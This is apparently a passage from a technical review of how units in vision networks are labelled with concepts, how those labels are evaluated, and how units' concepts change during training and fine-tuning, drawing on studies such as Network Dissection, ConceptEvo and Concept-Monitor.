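| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 52.8% | 99.99% | no |
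| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Raters estimate the measure in the first row when they look at top-activating images. It never falls when labels are added, which is the terrier problem again. Accuracy does badly in both tests because most images neither show the concept nor activate the unit, and every label is counted as correct on those images.

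Three other measures pass. F1 always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The area under the precision-recall curve works better than the AUC for rare concepts. The third, cosine similarity, can change considerably when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations.

A poor choice of images can make a good measure unreliable. Some studies calculate the correlation on a sample in which half the images are those the unit responds to most strongly and the rest are random. With this sampling, the correlation fell for only 60% of units when labels were added.

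*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also used units with known concepts to test how reliably each measure scored the correct label above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, correlation scored highest, at 0.88. IoU scored 0.81, CoSy's AUC 0.76 and MAD 0.70. Ratings of only the active images would score 0.67.

The paper stresses that passing the tests is a minimum requirement. IoU passes, which supports Network Dissection's choice of measure but not its cut-off of 0.04, and the highest IoU a large concept can reach is still low. The failed measures are still useful. Generated pictures can show what share of a concept activates the unit, and raters can judge what share of the active images fits the label. The paper suggests combining the two, since each measures what the other misses.

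The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of labelling methods. *LINE* compares its method with Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a language model to summarise captions of a unit's top images. On four ResNets, Describe-and-Dissect had the lowest average AUC of the four methods, at 0.83. But it tied with LINE for the highest correlation with real photographs, at about 0.06.

### Cheaper ratings from people

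Calculating the correlation requires a judgement on every image, which is expensive if people make the judgements. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also known as *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) put the cost of having three raters judge each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at about $600 per label. They looked for ways to estimate the correlation from far fewer ratings.

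Choosing images at random doesn't work well for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show lighthouses, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none. The team therefore used importance sampling, which chooses the most informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, first estimates how well the label fits each image. The chance of choosing an image is roughly proportional to the size of this product:

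(activation − average activation) × (SigLIP's estimate − average estimate)

Both factors are first divided by their standard deviations, and their product is largest for images that activate the unit strongly and probably show the concept. An image that is 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample gets a weight of 1/100, so SigLIP's mistakes mainly make the result noisier rather than consistently too high or too low. Importance sampling reached a similar accuracy with about one-thirtieth of the images.

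Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with clear concepts such as lizards, they were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, they would falsely report a lighthouse in about 6,500 of the 49,950 images without one, and correctly report only 43 or 44. Taking a majority vote helps, but it doesn't account for how unlikely each image was to show the concept.

Bayes' rule takes this into account. Suppose a concept has a 1% chance of appearing in an image, and two raters both report it. The probability that it is really there is

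(0.01 × 0.87²) ÷ (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31

A majority vote would treat this image as certain to be an example. If SigLIP's starting probability had been 50%, the same two reports would have raised it to 98%.

Pooling the ratings this way reduced the number needed by a further factor of about five, but only with SigLIP's estimates as the starting probabilities. With a starting probability of 1% for every image, the method did about as well as a majority vote. Most of the fivefold reduction therefore comes from combining SigLIP's estimates with the human ratings, so the version of the study that needs the fewest ratings is not a purely human check.

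Oikarinen and colleagues then compared five methods on 100 random units from a late layer of each of two ImageNet networks. One method, MAIA, is a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test hypotheses about a unit. Two raters judged each of 90 images per label, at a cost of $0.72. The table gives the average correlations for each starting probability.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed 1% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B, fixed 1% | ViT-B, SigLIP |
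|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. This version uses SigLIP to find its labels, so the columns based on SigLIP's estimates could favour it, but it also led in the other columns. The team attributes this to its being the only method designed to fit the whole range of a unit's activations. The two methods based on large language models concentrate on the strongest responses, which can make their labels too specific. The quality of their labels also varied more from unit to unit.

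The order of the other methods is less certain. CLIP-Dissect was second overall, but Describe-and-Dissect scored higher on the ResNet-50 with the fixed starting probability, by less than the standard error. The study covered only late layers of ImageNet networks. Network Dissection did poorly in an automatic preliminary round and was left out of the human comparison, although Broden's concepts might suit early layers or scene networks better.

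Even the best labels, those from Linear Explanations, averaged a correlation of only 0.19 over the four columns. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activation.

Labels that combine several concepts can score higher than single-concept labels. Linear Explanations can also describe a unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In the automatic round, which used SigLIP's judgements instead of people's, a version of this method that learns from class names scored 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with about four on the ResNet-50. On the same network, Mu and Andreas's three-concept formulas, which use AND, OR and NOT, scored 0.14, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection's single concepts. Weights may help because they can represent strong and weak responses, whereas the formulas only divide images into those that fit and those that don't.

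### Do larger networks have clearer units?

Low scores could be caused by the units instead of the labels. If small networks have to pack several concepts into each unit, larger ones might have clearer units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this without labels, so a poor choice of words could not affect the result.

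Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then had to choose which of two new images activated the unit more. The study covered 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 participants per unit. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

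Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand, and units in the newer ConvNeXt and ViT were slightly harder to understand than those in GoogLeNet. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. In the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, units in later layers were easier to understand than those in earlier layers, so more data may have shifted the clear units to later layers without increasing their number.

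These results don't rule out an effect at much larger sizes. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters already existed, but its weights were not public. The networks also differed in architecture and training method, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two new images was among the most activating in ImageNet and the other was among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the more activating image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and it dropped further at the 95th and 85th. Units that were easy to understand in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

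If people can't predict a unit's moderate responses from its top images, a short label summarising those images is unlikely to do better. A method that also uses the weaker responses has more information, which fits the success of Linear Explanations.

### How the probe dataset affects labels and scores

A label's score depends on the probe dataset as well as the unit. In the terrier example, "dog" has an IoU of 0.20 because the dataset has 4,000 dogs of other kinds. If it had only 100 of these, the IoU would be 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 0.91, even though the unit and the label were the same. If all the dogs were terriers, "dog" and "terrier" would both score 1, and no measure could show which was right.

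The probe dataset also affects which label a method chooses. INVERT's label for one unit changed when Bykov and colleagues added watermarked pictures, and CLIP-Dissect named far fewer output units correctly with CIFAR-100's images than with ImageNet's. The network stayed the same in both cases, so a different label alone does not show that a unit has changed.

A label may fit the images used to choose it partly by luck, so *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends testing it on separate images. Kopf and colleagues did this, finding labels with training images and using validation images as controls. But separate images from the same collection tend to have the same gaps. If a collection has no spaniels, neither set can show that "dog" is too generic a label for a terrier unit.

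### What a sound validation should report

The two most useful figures are the share of a unit's active images that fit the label and the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. For "dog" on the terrier unit, these are 100% and 20%, so the label should be narrower. An IoU of 0.20 alone could also come from a label that is too specific. Because both shares depend on the cutoff between active and inactive, researchers should also report a correlation over all the images.

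A report of these figures should say which images the researchers used, whether the labelling method had already used them, and how common the concept is among them. It should also say who or what decided which images show the concept, and how often those judgements are wrong. If a model such as SigLIP made those judgements, readers also need to know whether the labelling method used the same model. The scores of randomly chosen labels on the same units give a baseline. The units should be a random sample, and the report should give the spread of their scores as well as the average.

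When a unit's label changes between training checkpoints, researchers should also score both the old and new labels at both checkpoints, using the same images. If the two labels, such as "zebra" and "stripes", score almost equally well at each checkpoint, the new label probably doesn't reflect a change in the unit.

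## Training snapshots of AlexNet: when detectors appear and change

The first study to follow labels through training began as an experiment in *Network Dissection*. Bau and colleagues saved snapshots of an AlexNet at intervals while it learned to classify scenes in Places205, then labelled the 256 conv5 units in each. A follow-up paper by Zhou and colleagues added the histories of single units and two fine-tuning experiments. The team used Broden for every snapshot, so the images and available labels stayed the same.

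### When the detectors appear

Object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 iterations, or about 3% of the baseline network's 300,000. At 256 images per iteration, the network had processed 2.56 million images by then, slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million in Places205. The full training took 32 passes.

The iteration at which a detector appears depends on the cut-off. If a unit's IoU with "bed" climbs steadily from 0.01 to 0.12, the unit counts as a detector only once it passes 0.04, and with a lower cut-off it would count sooner. At 10,000 iterations, some units matched their concepts well enough to count, but those matches must have started improving before then.

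In a workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues report how many object detectors they found in conv5 of two fully trained AlexNets. The network trained on Places had 81 detectors for 40 different objects, while the one trained on ImageNet had 49 detectors for 21 objects.

The team kept training well past the baseline's stopping point, to 2.4 million iterations in the 2017 paper and 3 million, or 320 passes through the same images, in the follow-up. The workshop paper plots iterations on a logarithmic axis, so the stretch from 300,000 to 3 million is as wide as the stretch from 30,000 to 300,000. If a layer gained ten concepts in each stretch, the line would be equally steep in both, although the second ten took ten times as long. Zhou and colleagues comment mainly on when detectors first appear, and they report no point at which one category of concept gives way to another.

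They also plot accuracy on the validation pictures. AlexNets trained for 300,000 iterations reach about 50%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 205 scenes. Accuracy rises along with the number of detectors, but this doesn't show that the detectors produce the accuracy, because almost anything that grows during training would rise with it. The rotation test showed that a layer can lose most of its unique detectors without losing accuracy. In one of the fine-tuning experiments, the number of object detectors even fell slowly while the network learned its new task.

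*GAN Dissection* reports similar growth in a generator of bedroom pictures. As training went on, more units in the examined layer matched objects, the matches covered more kinds of object, and the average IoU rose. The growth is therefore less likely to be peculiar to AlexNet. However, these scores are harder to interpret, because Bau and colleagues labelled the units using pictures the generator made, and this type of generator makes only low-resolution pictures early in training. Beds are harder to find in a small, crude picture, so some of the low early scores may come from the pictures and not from the units.

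The figure of 10,000 iterations comes from a single training run. Three more AlexNets with different random starting weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors, but the only published curve over time is for the baseline. The other networks may have developed at a different pace, and a different learning rate or batch size could easily change when detectors first appear. The experiment indicates that this AlexNet's first object detectors appeared around the end of its first pass through the data, but it gives no reason to expect the same iteration number in another network.

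### Following single units

Zhou and colleagues traced the labels of six units. Unit 138 was already detecting snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass through the training data. That is earlier than the 10,000 iterations given for the onset of object and part detectors, but the paper's label, "mountain snowy", looks like the name of a scene category. Snowy mountains may also be easy to learn, because large white areas under a blue sky set them apart from most other scenes.

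Units 74 and 108 both detected roads at first, but unit 74 later detected cars and unit 108 detected airplanes. This suggests that each unit first responded to a surface and then narrowed to the vehicles that stand on it. Each unit may also have hardly changed, with a second label overtaking the first by a small margin.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose roads cover 4% of the pixels in the relevant pictures, cars cover 1%, and the unit is active on 0.5%, as usual. The table shows the unit at three snapshots.

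| Snapshot | Share of active region on roads | Share on cars | IoU, "road" | IoU, "car" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 16% | 0.059 | 0.056 | road |
| Second | 50% | 18% | 0.059 | 0.064 | car |
| Third | 20% | 55% | 0.023 | 0.224 | car |

Between the first two snapshots, the unit's label changes to "car" even though only 2% of its active region moves onto cars. The unit is still active on roads far more than on cars, but "car" becomes the top label because cars cover fewer pixels, which makes the union smaller. The unit actually becomes a car detector between the second and third snapshots, while its label stays the same, so a list of top labels would show the change too early.

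The workshop paper is more informative than such a list because it plots the IoU of the top concept at each snapshot. A rise in IoU from 0.06 to 0.22 is much better evidence of a real change than a new label with the same IoU. The plot omits the second-best concept, so it can't show how close the two scores were when the top label changed. Freiesleben's objection that a cut-off of 0.04 is too low is especially relevant here, because a unit whose best matches all score around 0.05 can change labels several times while responding to much the same patches.

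Researchers could check more directly, without labels, by recording the unit's activations on the same pictures at both snapshots and correlating them. If the correlation is close to 1, the unit is responding as it did before, even if its label changed. A low correlation with an unchanged label would reveal a change like the one between the second and third snapshots.

The snapshots are also too far apart to show exactly when a detector appears. A unit that has no label at iteration 1,000 and detects roads at iteration 3,000 could have started at any time in between, or detected something else for a while. More frequent snapshots would help, particularly during the first pass. Six units are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of 256, since units with a clear history make the best illustrations. They show that a unit's label can settle early or change late, but not how often either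 happens.

### No texture stage

Bau and colleagues found no evidence that units in conv5, a late layer, become texture or material detectors during training before they become object or part detectors. One might expect such a sequence, with units responding first to fur and later to dogs, because trained networks detect colours and textures in their early layers and objects in their late ones.

The team counted unique detectors separately for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. If most units had passed through a texture stage, the texture count should have risen first and then fallen as the object count grew. A few such changes could go unnoticed, because the texture count stays the same when one unit leaves the group and another enters it.

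Network Dissection is also poorly suited to finding this stage. In the human check, raters rejected most of its labels for conv5 texture units in the finished network, so it may well mislabel such units in a half-trained one too. The ceiling on IoU also makes colour units hard to detect. Bau and colleagues mention only textures and materials in their example, but their method could barely have detected a stage in which many units responded to white or brown.

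The road units cast further doubt on the category labels. Broden treats a road as an object, so a unit that changes from road to car stays within one category, which is consistent with the finding. But a road is also a smooth grey surface, and "road" could be the best match for a unit that responded to smooth grey surfaces in general. That unit's change to detecting cars would then be close to the sequence from surface to object that the team did not find.

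The result rules out the possibility that conv5 first develops many good texture detectors and later converts them into detectors for other concepts. It provides much less evidence about the period before 10,000 iterations, when few units matched any object or part well enough to count as detectors. Later findings on other networks are mixed. One unit in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) changed from detecting dark backgrounds to detecting heads with a dark eye, while most units in *Concept-Monitor* (2023) kept their concepts after an early period of change.

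### From a white dog to a waterfall

Changes in units are easier to trace during fine-tuning because the units already have labels when training starts. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to classify Places365, and one trained on Places to classify ImageNet. The fine-tuned networks learned faster than networks trained from random weights and were almost as accurate by the end.

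When AlexNet trained on ImageNet was retrained on Places, the number of unique object detectors fell at first and then kept rising. When it was retrained from Places to ImageNet, the number declined slowly. Both trends are consistent with the totals for finished networks, which are 40 objects for Places and 21 for ImageNet. The early fall probably occurred because some units stopped matching an old concept before they matched a new one well enough to pass the cut-off.

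From ImageNet to Places, 139 of 256 units (54%) kept their concept, and 135 (53%) did in the other direction. Random relabelling would preserve far fewer, so the networks reused much of what they had learned. This probably explains why they learned faster.

The other half is harder to interpret. The percentages cover all 256 units, and in the AlexNet that MIT CSAIL labelled unit by unit, most conv5 units scored below 0.04. If the fine-tuned networks were similar, many of the labels that changed may have been poor matches both before and after, and some of these changes would be switches between concepts with close scores. The experiment also lacks a control, such as another AlexNet trained further on ImageNet for the same number of iterations, which would show what share of labels changes without a new task.

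Zhou and colleagues then compared the old and new concepts of the 117 units that had changed when training switched from ImageNet to Places. They judged the two concepts to be similar in shape for 47 units, in texture for 31, in colour for 18 and in type of object for 13. The remaining 8 showed no clear pattern.

The most striking change was in unit 15, which first detected white dogs and ended up detecting waterfalls. Its top label changed first to "white", then to "crystalline", a texture, and finally to "waterfall". White fur and falling water are similar in colour and to some extent in texture, so the unit could start responding to waterfalls without a complete change in its weights. The two middle labels may not mark separate stages. A colour or texture that fitted both dogs and waterfalls moderately well could briefly have scored highest while the match with dogs was weakening and the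 match with waterfalls was still poor. Even so, Zhou and colleagues describe no unit trained from scratch that changed from an object to something quite different by way of a colour and a texture.

Other changes stayed closer to the original concept. Two dog units began to detect horses and cows, which makes sense because Places has categories such as pasture and corral. In the workshop paper, a unit that detected green became a baseball field unit. Several units in the Places network began detecting dogs or dog parts after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds. One of them, unit 132, switched from "hair" to "dog" early in fine-tuning.

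These examples suggest that fine-tuning tends to give a unit a new concept that looks like its old one. The count of 109 out of 117 is weaker support for this than it seems, because a pair of concepts could qualify in four ways, such as sharing a colour (a dog and a waterfall) or a shape (a wheel and a plate). Many random pairs would also qualify. Zhou and colleagues could have tested this by pairing each unit's old concept with another unit's new one and having people judge the shuffled pairs in the same way.

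### Class-selective units in the first epoch

The AlexNet snapshots show when labelled units appear, but not whether the network needs them at that point in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated this for class-selective units, which respond mainly to one category. Earlier work had found that removing these units from a trained network reduces its overall accuracy only slightly, so they asked why training produces them.

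They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured every unit's selectivity after each epoch, using almost the same formula as Morcos and colleagues. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's modules, which are successive groups of layers. In the first three modules it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, while in the last it stayed high. When they measured selectivity every 1,000 batches of 128 images, the rise was visible after 2,000 batches, or about a fifth of the first epoch. Since a unit can match a concept well without being class-selective, the early rise doesn't show that concept detectors appear and disappear in the same way.

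The team next ablated units at different epochs. They switched off a module's units one after another, starting with the most selective, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. In two of the first three modules, this did more harm early in training than later, and in the other the trend was less clear. Switching off units in random order did about the same harm at every epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective units matter more early in training. This is correct as a comparison with later epochs, but selective units in these three modules mattered less than average at every epoch, since removing random units did more harm. Selective units were more important than average only in the last module.

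The strongest evidence comes from suppressing selectivity during training. The team did this in the first three modules, using a penalty that two of its members, Leavitt and Morcos, had introduced earlier. The team set the penalty's weight, α, to −20, which is severe. An average selectivity of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the classification loss of a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000, or 6.9).

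| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, without a break | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From the start, for four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Close to a network without the penalty |

The timing of the penalty made a large difference. A penalty that began after one epoch and stayed on did almost no harm, so the networks can evidently do without much of this selectivity once they have had an epoch to develop it. Timing mattered more when the penalty was stronger. The start time made little difference at α = −1, but a gap between early and late starts appeared at −5 and widened at −10 and −20.

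Ranadive and colleagues call the early presence of these units critical to successful training. That is too strong, because the network in the second row of the table went without them in the first epoch and caught up once the penalty stopped. The results better fit the narrower claim that a network that has to learn with very little class selectivity from the start learns badly for as long as the restriction lasts.

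Encouraging selectivity during the first epoch or the first four epochs also reduced accuracy, even at α = 1. Strong intervention in either direction made the networks predict a few classes too often during the early epochs. Some of the harm may therefore come from disturbing the units' activations at a sensitive time, and not from the loss of class-selective units. Penalizing an unrelated property of the activations with similar strength would help to separate these two causes.

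Ranadive and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the early rise. Using a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment, they found that early and late modules represented the same pictures much more similarly in the first few epochs than afterwards. They suggest that the network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer, in which every module learns crude cues for the classes and the later modules reuse the cues of the earlier ones. A ResNet makes this easy because its skip connections carry the output of one layer past the next. AlexNet has no skip connections, so this might not happen there.

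In the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity rose early only in the last two modules, but suppressing it from the start still did more harm than suppressing it from epoch 5. The harm from early suppression therefore appears in all three networks, while the rise and fall of selectivity across the first three modules may be specific to the largest.

The published AlexNet curve covers only conv5, the network's last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, selectivity stayed high only in the last module, while class-selective units in earlier modules appeared during the first pass and then partly disappeared. If concept detectors in AlexNet's conv2 or conv3 also appeared and then disappeared, the curve would not show them.

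## ConceptEvo and Concept-Monitor: following units from epoch to epoch

A list of top labels, like those for the six AlexNet units, doesn't show that a switch from "dog" to "wolf" is a smaller change than a switch from "dog" to "waterfall". It also doesn't help compare two networks, because unit 74 in one doesn't correspond to unit 74 in the other.

Two methods follow units between epochs by giving every unit a position at every checkpoint on a map, with similar concepts close together. ConceptEvo, which Haekyu Park and colleagues described in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (released in 2022 and published in 2023), places units according to the images they respond to. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng's *Concept-Monitor* (2023) places them according to words. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) matched features between epochs by correlating their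 activations, without such a map.

### A map made from shared images

ConceptEvo starts from one fully trained network, the base network, and adds other networks and earlier epochs afterwards:

1. For each unit in the base network, the program finds the ten images that produce the highest peak in the unit's activation map. It searches a random tenth of ImageNet, about 120,000 images.
2. For each image, it lists the units that have the image in their top ten, shuffles the list and pairs each unit with the next one. It repeats the shuffling, so units that share many top images form a pair many times.
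3. It gives each unit a random position, which is a list of 30 numbers. It then adjusts the positions to bring paired units together and push randomly chosen units apart.
4. It looks for a position for each image, such that the average position of a unit's ten images is as close as possible to the position of the unit.
5. To place a unit from another network or epoch, it finds that unit's top ten images and averages their positions.

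In step 3, the program minimises

J₁ = −Σ [log σ(vₙ · vₘ) + Σ log(1 − σ(vₙ · vᵣ)) + Σ log(1 − σ(vₘ · vᵣ))]

where n and m are a pair, vₙ is the position of unit n, and each inner sum runs over three random units r. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If two paired units have an inner product of 2, σ is 0.88 and the pair adds only 0.13 to J₁. If a unit has the same inner product with a random unit, the penalty is −log(0.12), or about 2.1, so the program moves those two apart.

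Step 4 minimises half the sum of the squared distances between each base unit's position and the average position of its top ten images. If an image is not in any base unit's top ten, the program places it indirectly, near images that strongly activate the same units.

A separate map for each epoch would not work. J₁ depends only on inner products, so rotating a map doesn't change how good it is, and a unit might seem to have moved when only the map had rotated. Park and colleagues saw this when they applied an older method, NeuroCartography, to a VGG16 one epoch at a time. The car units flipped, turned and shifted between epochs. In ConceptEvo they stayed in the same area because the image positions don't change.

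A new checkpoint requires only steps 1 and 5, which take less than an hour on one graphics processor. An epoch of training for ConvNeXt, the newest network in the study, takes about an hour and a half, so the map can keep up with training.

The averaging in step 5 pulls a unit whose ten top images have nothing in common toward the middle of the map, because the positions of unrelated images partly cancel out. If the image positions were independent, averages of ten would be about a third (1/√10) as spread out as the images themselves. Early in training, many units probably have top images with little in common, so they would crowd together even if they responded to quite different things.

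### Do neighbouring units look alike?

The map has no labels, so a person has to look at image patches to find out what a region represents. Park and colleagues tested whether 260 Mechanical Turk workers saw a shared concept within clusters on the map. A task showed six units, with nine image patches for each. Five units came from the same cluster, and the sixth was a random intruder. The workers, who did not know about the intruder, selected the units that seemed similar and briefly described what they shared.

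The workers' choices separated cluster members from intruders with an AUC of 0.90 when all the units came from the base network, and 0.86 when they came from different networks and epochs. Different workers also described the same cluster in fairly similar terms. The text similarity between their descriptions averaged 0.40 within the base network and 0.38 across networks and epochs, compared with 0.28 for random pairs of descriptions. It was 0.455 for groups that the researchers had picked by hand.

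This is good evidence that the map groups units with similar top images, even when the units come from different checkpoints. It doesn't show that short moves on the map are meaningful, because a random intruder usually differs a lot from the other five. A harder test would take the intruder from a neighbouring cluster, or show the same unit at two epochs and ask whether its concept had changed.

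### Which changes matter to a class

A unit can change a great deal without any effect on a particular class. Park and colleagues therefore estimated how much each change helps the network to recognise the class. Let Z be the activations of a layer for one picture at epoch t, and ΔZ the change in one unit's activation map between epoch t and a later epoch t′, with zeros for all the other units. The sensitivity of a class to the change is

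S = ∇h(Z) · ΔZ

where h calculates the class score from the layer's activations, and its gradient ∇h gives the effect of a small increase in each activation. Suppose a unit's map has only two values, which go from 1 and 0 to 3 and 1, so that ΔZ is (2, 1). If the gradient is 0.4 at the first location and −0.2 at the second, S is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and the change favours the class. The importance of the change is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive.

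In a VGG16, one unit changed from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, and this change had an importance of 0.92 for the class "bow tie". Several other changes that mattered to this class were towards necks and faces. Over 70% of the bow tie pictures showed a person wearing one.

The importance score counts only the sign of S, so a change that raises the class score only slightly in 92% of the pictures also gets 0.92. To test whether the scores were related to accuracy, the team ranked the units of a layer by importance for each of 100 random classes and divided them into four equal groups. They then reversed the changes in one group at a time by running the later network with that group's activation maps from the earlier epoch. In VGG16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, accuracy fell most when they reversed the most important group. Reversing a random quarter of the units lowered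 accuracy less than reversing the second group and more than reversing the third. Reversing the least important group sometimes improved accuracy.

The ranking therefore identifies changes that the network uses, and the result also held on test pictures. But a unit can change in this way without changing concept. If its activations doubled during training, ΔZ would be large even though its top images stayed the same, and undoing the doubling could considerably harm the network's performance.

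### A map made from words

Khan and colleagues avoided the base network by placing units among the words that describe them. A labelling method, usually CLIP-Dissect, first scores how well each concept fits a unit. CLIP's text encoder gives each concept wᵢ a position, f(wᵢ), and the unit's position is a weighted average:

uₙ = Σ λᵢ f(wᵢ), with λᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the unit's score for concept i, and the temperature, T, controls how much of the weight goes to the highest-scoring concepts. Suppose a unit scores 0.30 for "striped", 0.29 for "zigzagged" and 0.20 for "kitchen". At T = 0.01, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero, so the unit lies between the two textures on the map. At T = 0.5, they are 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29, and almost every unit would be near the centre. The team used 0.01 for its main run after finding that 0.5 made the network look nearly the same at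 every epoch.

Because words and units share the map, a researcher can mark any word on it as an anchor and see which units approach it. Khan and colleagues used this to measure how well a layer covers a set of anchors, A:

anchor distance = (1/|A|) × Σ minⱼ ‖uⱼ − f(aᵢ)‖

The anchor distance is the average distance from each anchor aᵢ to its nearest unit. For two anchors whose nearest units are 0.2 and 0.6 away, it is 0.4. The anchors were normally all the concepts in Broden, so a low value means that most of them have a unit nearby.

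Anchor distance needs no cut-off between detectors and other units, which is an advantage over counting unique detectors. But like that count, it favours wide layers, because an extra unit can shorten the distance from an anchor to its nearest unit but can't lengthen it. A ResNet-50 scored 0.31 and a ResNet-18 scored 0.39, but the ResNet-50 has four times as many units in the layer.

### From textures to scenes in a ResNet-18

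Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 40 epochs on part of Places365, with 1,000 pictures per category, and reached 47.5% accuracy. They examined the network at the end of epochs 0, 10 and 39, counting from 0.

After the first epoch, the units of the last convolutional layer lay close together near the anchor "texture". Their top images showed lines, patterns and textures; unit 168, for example, was labeled "zigzagged". No units counted as detectors of objects or scenes. By epoch 10 the units had spread out, and many had labels for objects and scenes. Two of the three units that the team followed closely were already near their final positions and kept their concepts for the remaining 29 epochs. The two layers before the last one kept more texture and material concepts until the end of training.

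The move away from textures seems to depend on the training task. The team trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and another on adversarial versions, in which an attack alters each pixel slightly to make the network fail. The two networks' concepts were similar until about epoch 5 and then diverged. The table compares the networks after 40 epochs.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
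|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal pictures | 94.3% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures | about 0% | 50.0% |
| Units labelled with a colour | 2 | 30 |
| Units labelled "dog" | 15 | 1 |
| Units labelled "car" | 11 | 3 |
| Units labelled "cat" | 10 | 3 |

A likely reason is that small pixel changes can disrupt the fine patterns that distinguish a cat from a dog but hardly affect the overall colour of a region. Khan and colleagues suggest that the loss of object units may explain the lower accuracy on normal pictures. The comparison can't establish this, because the training method changed both the number of object units and the accuracy.

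Fine-tuning on medical images moved units in the opposite direction. The team fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 to grade eye damage from diabetes, which shows up as dots and patches on the retina. The number of object and scene units fell, while the number of texture and material units stayed level or increased. The average distance between units on the map fell only from 0.735 to 0.726, so the labels are better evidence of the change than the map.

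### Concepts in a pruned network before retraining

The pruning case study is unusual because the units that gained concepts had random weights. Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed 40% of its weights, returned the rest to their random starting values and trained it again. They did this in eight stages, and accuracy after training fell only from 94.3% to 91.2%. The method comes from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task by itself.

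The team labelled the units each time after resetting the remaining weights to their starting values, before any retraining. The share of units with a clear label increased with each round of pruning. The remaining weights were still random, so the improvement must have come from the choice of which weights to remove. That choice depended on the trained network, so it carried some information about the task. Most of the new labels described simple things such as colours.

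### Rewarding a network for diverse concepts

If good networks have diverse concepts, rewarding diversity might produce better networks. Khan and colleagues added the anchor distance to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + β × anchor distance

Concept-Monitor set β to 1 and estimated the anchor distance from each batch of training pictures, using a version of the CLIP-Dissect score that can be optimised directly during training. The table shows the results on Places365.

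| Network | Accuracy | Units with a clear label | Anchor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 47.48 ± 0.13% | 106 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, with the reward | 48.33 ± 0.08% | 148 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 49.12 ± 0.44% | 544 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, with the reward | 49.32 ± 0.02% | 361 | 0.27 |

The ResNet-18's gain of 0.85 percentage points is well outside the variation between runs, but the ResNet-50's gain of 0.2 points is not. The ResNet-50 also ended up with a third fewer clearly labelled units even though its anchor distance improved, so covering more concepts doesn't necessarily make more units interpretable. The lower anchor distances are weak evidence by themselves, because training minimised that measure.

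### What goes wrong in failed training

Both groups also deliberately trained networks badly. Khan and colleagues repeated the Places365 run with a learning rate that was too high and never decreased. The learning rate sets the size of each weight change. The network reached only 3% accuracy, and its anchor distance was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the normal run. Its units never spread out as they did in the normal network.

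Park and colleagues found that the concepts in a VGG16 instead spread out and then collapsed. They measured diversity by differential entropy, which is higher when the units are more widely spread over the map. If the pattern keeps its shape, each fall of 0.69 means its width has halved. The rates in brackets are those that work well for each network.

| Network | Learning rate | Entropy at successive epochs |
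|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.01 | 1.10 (epoch 0), 1.90 (5), 2.06 (21), 2.09 (207) |
| VGG16 | 0.05 (0.01) | 1.89 (3), 1.48 (12), −1.80 (13), −1.80 (14) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.02 (0.004) | 1.83 (13), 1.64 (14), 1.59 (15), 1.52 (16) |
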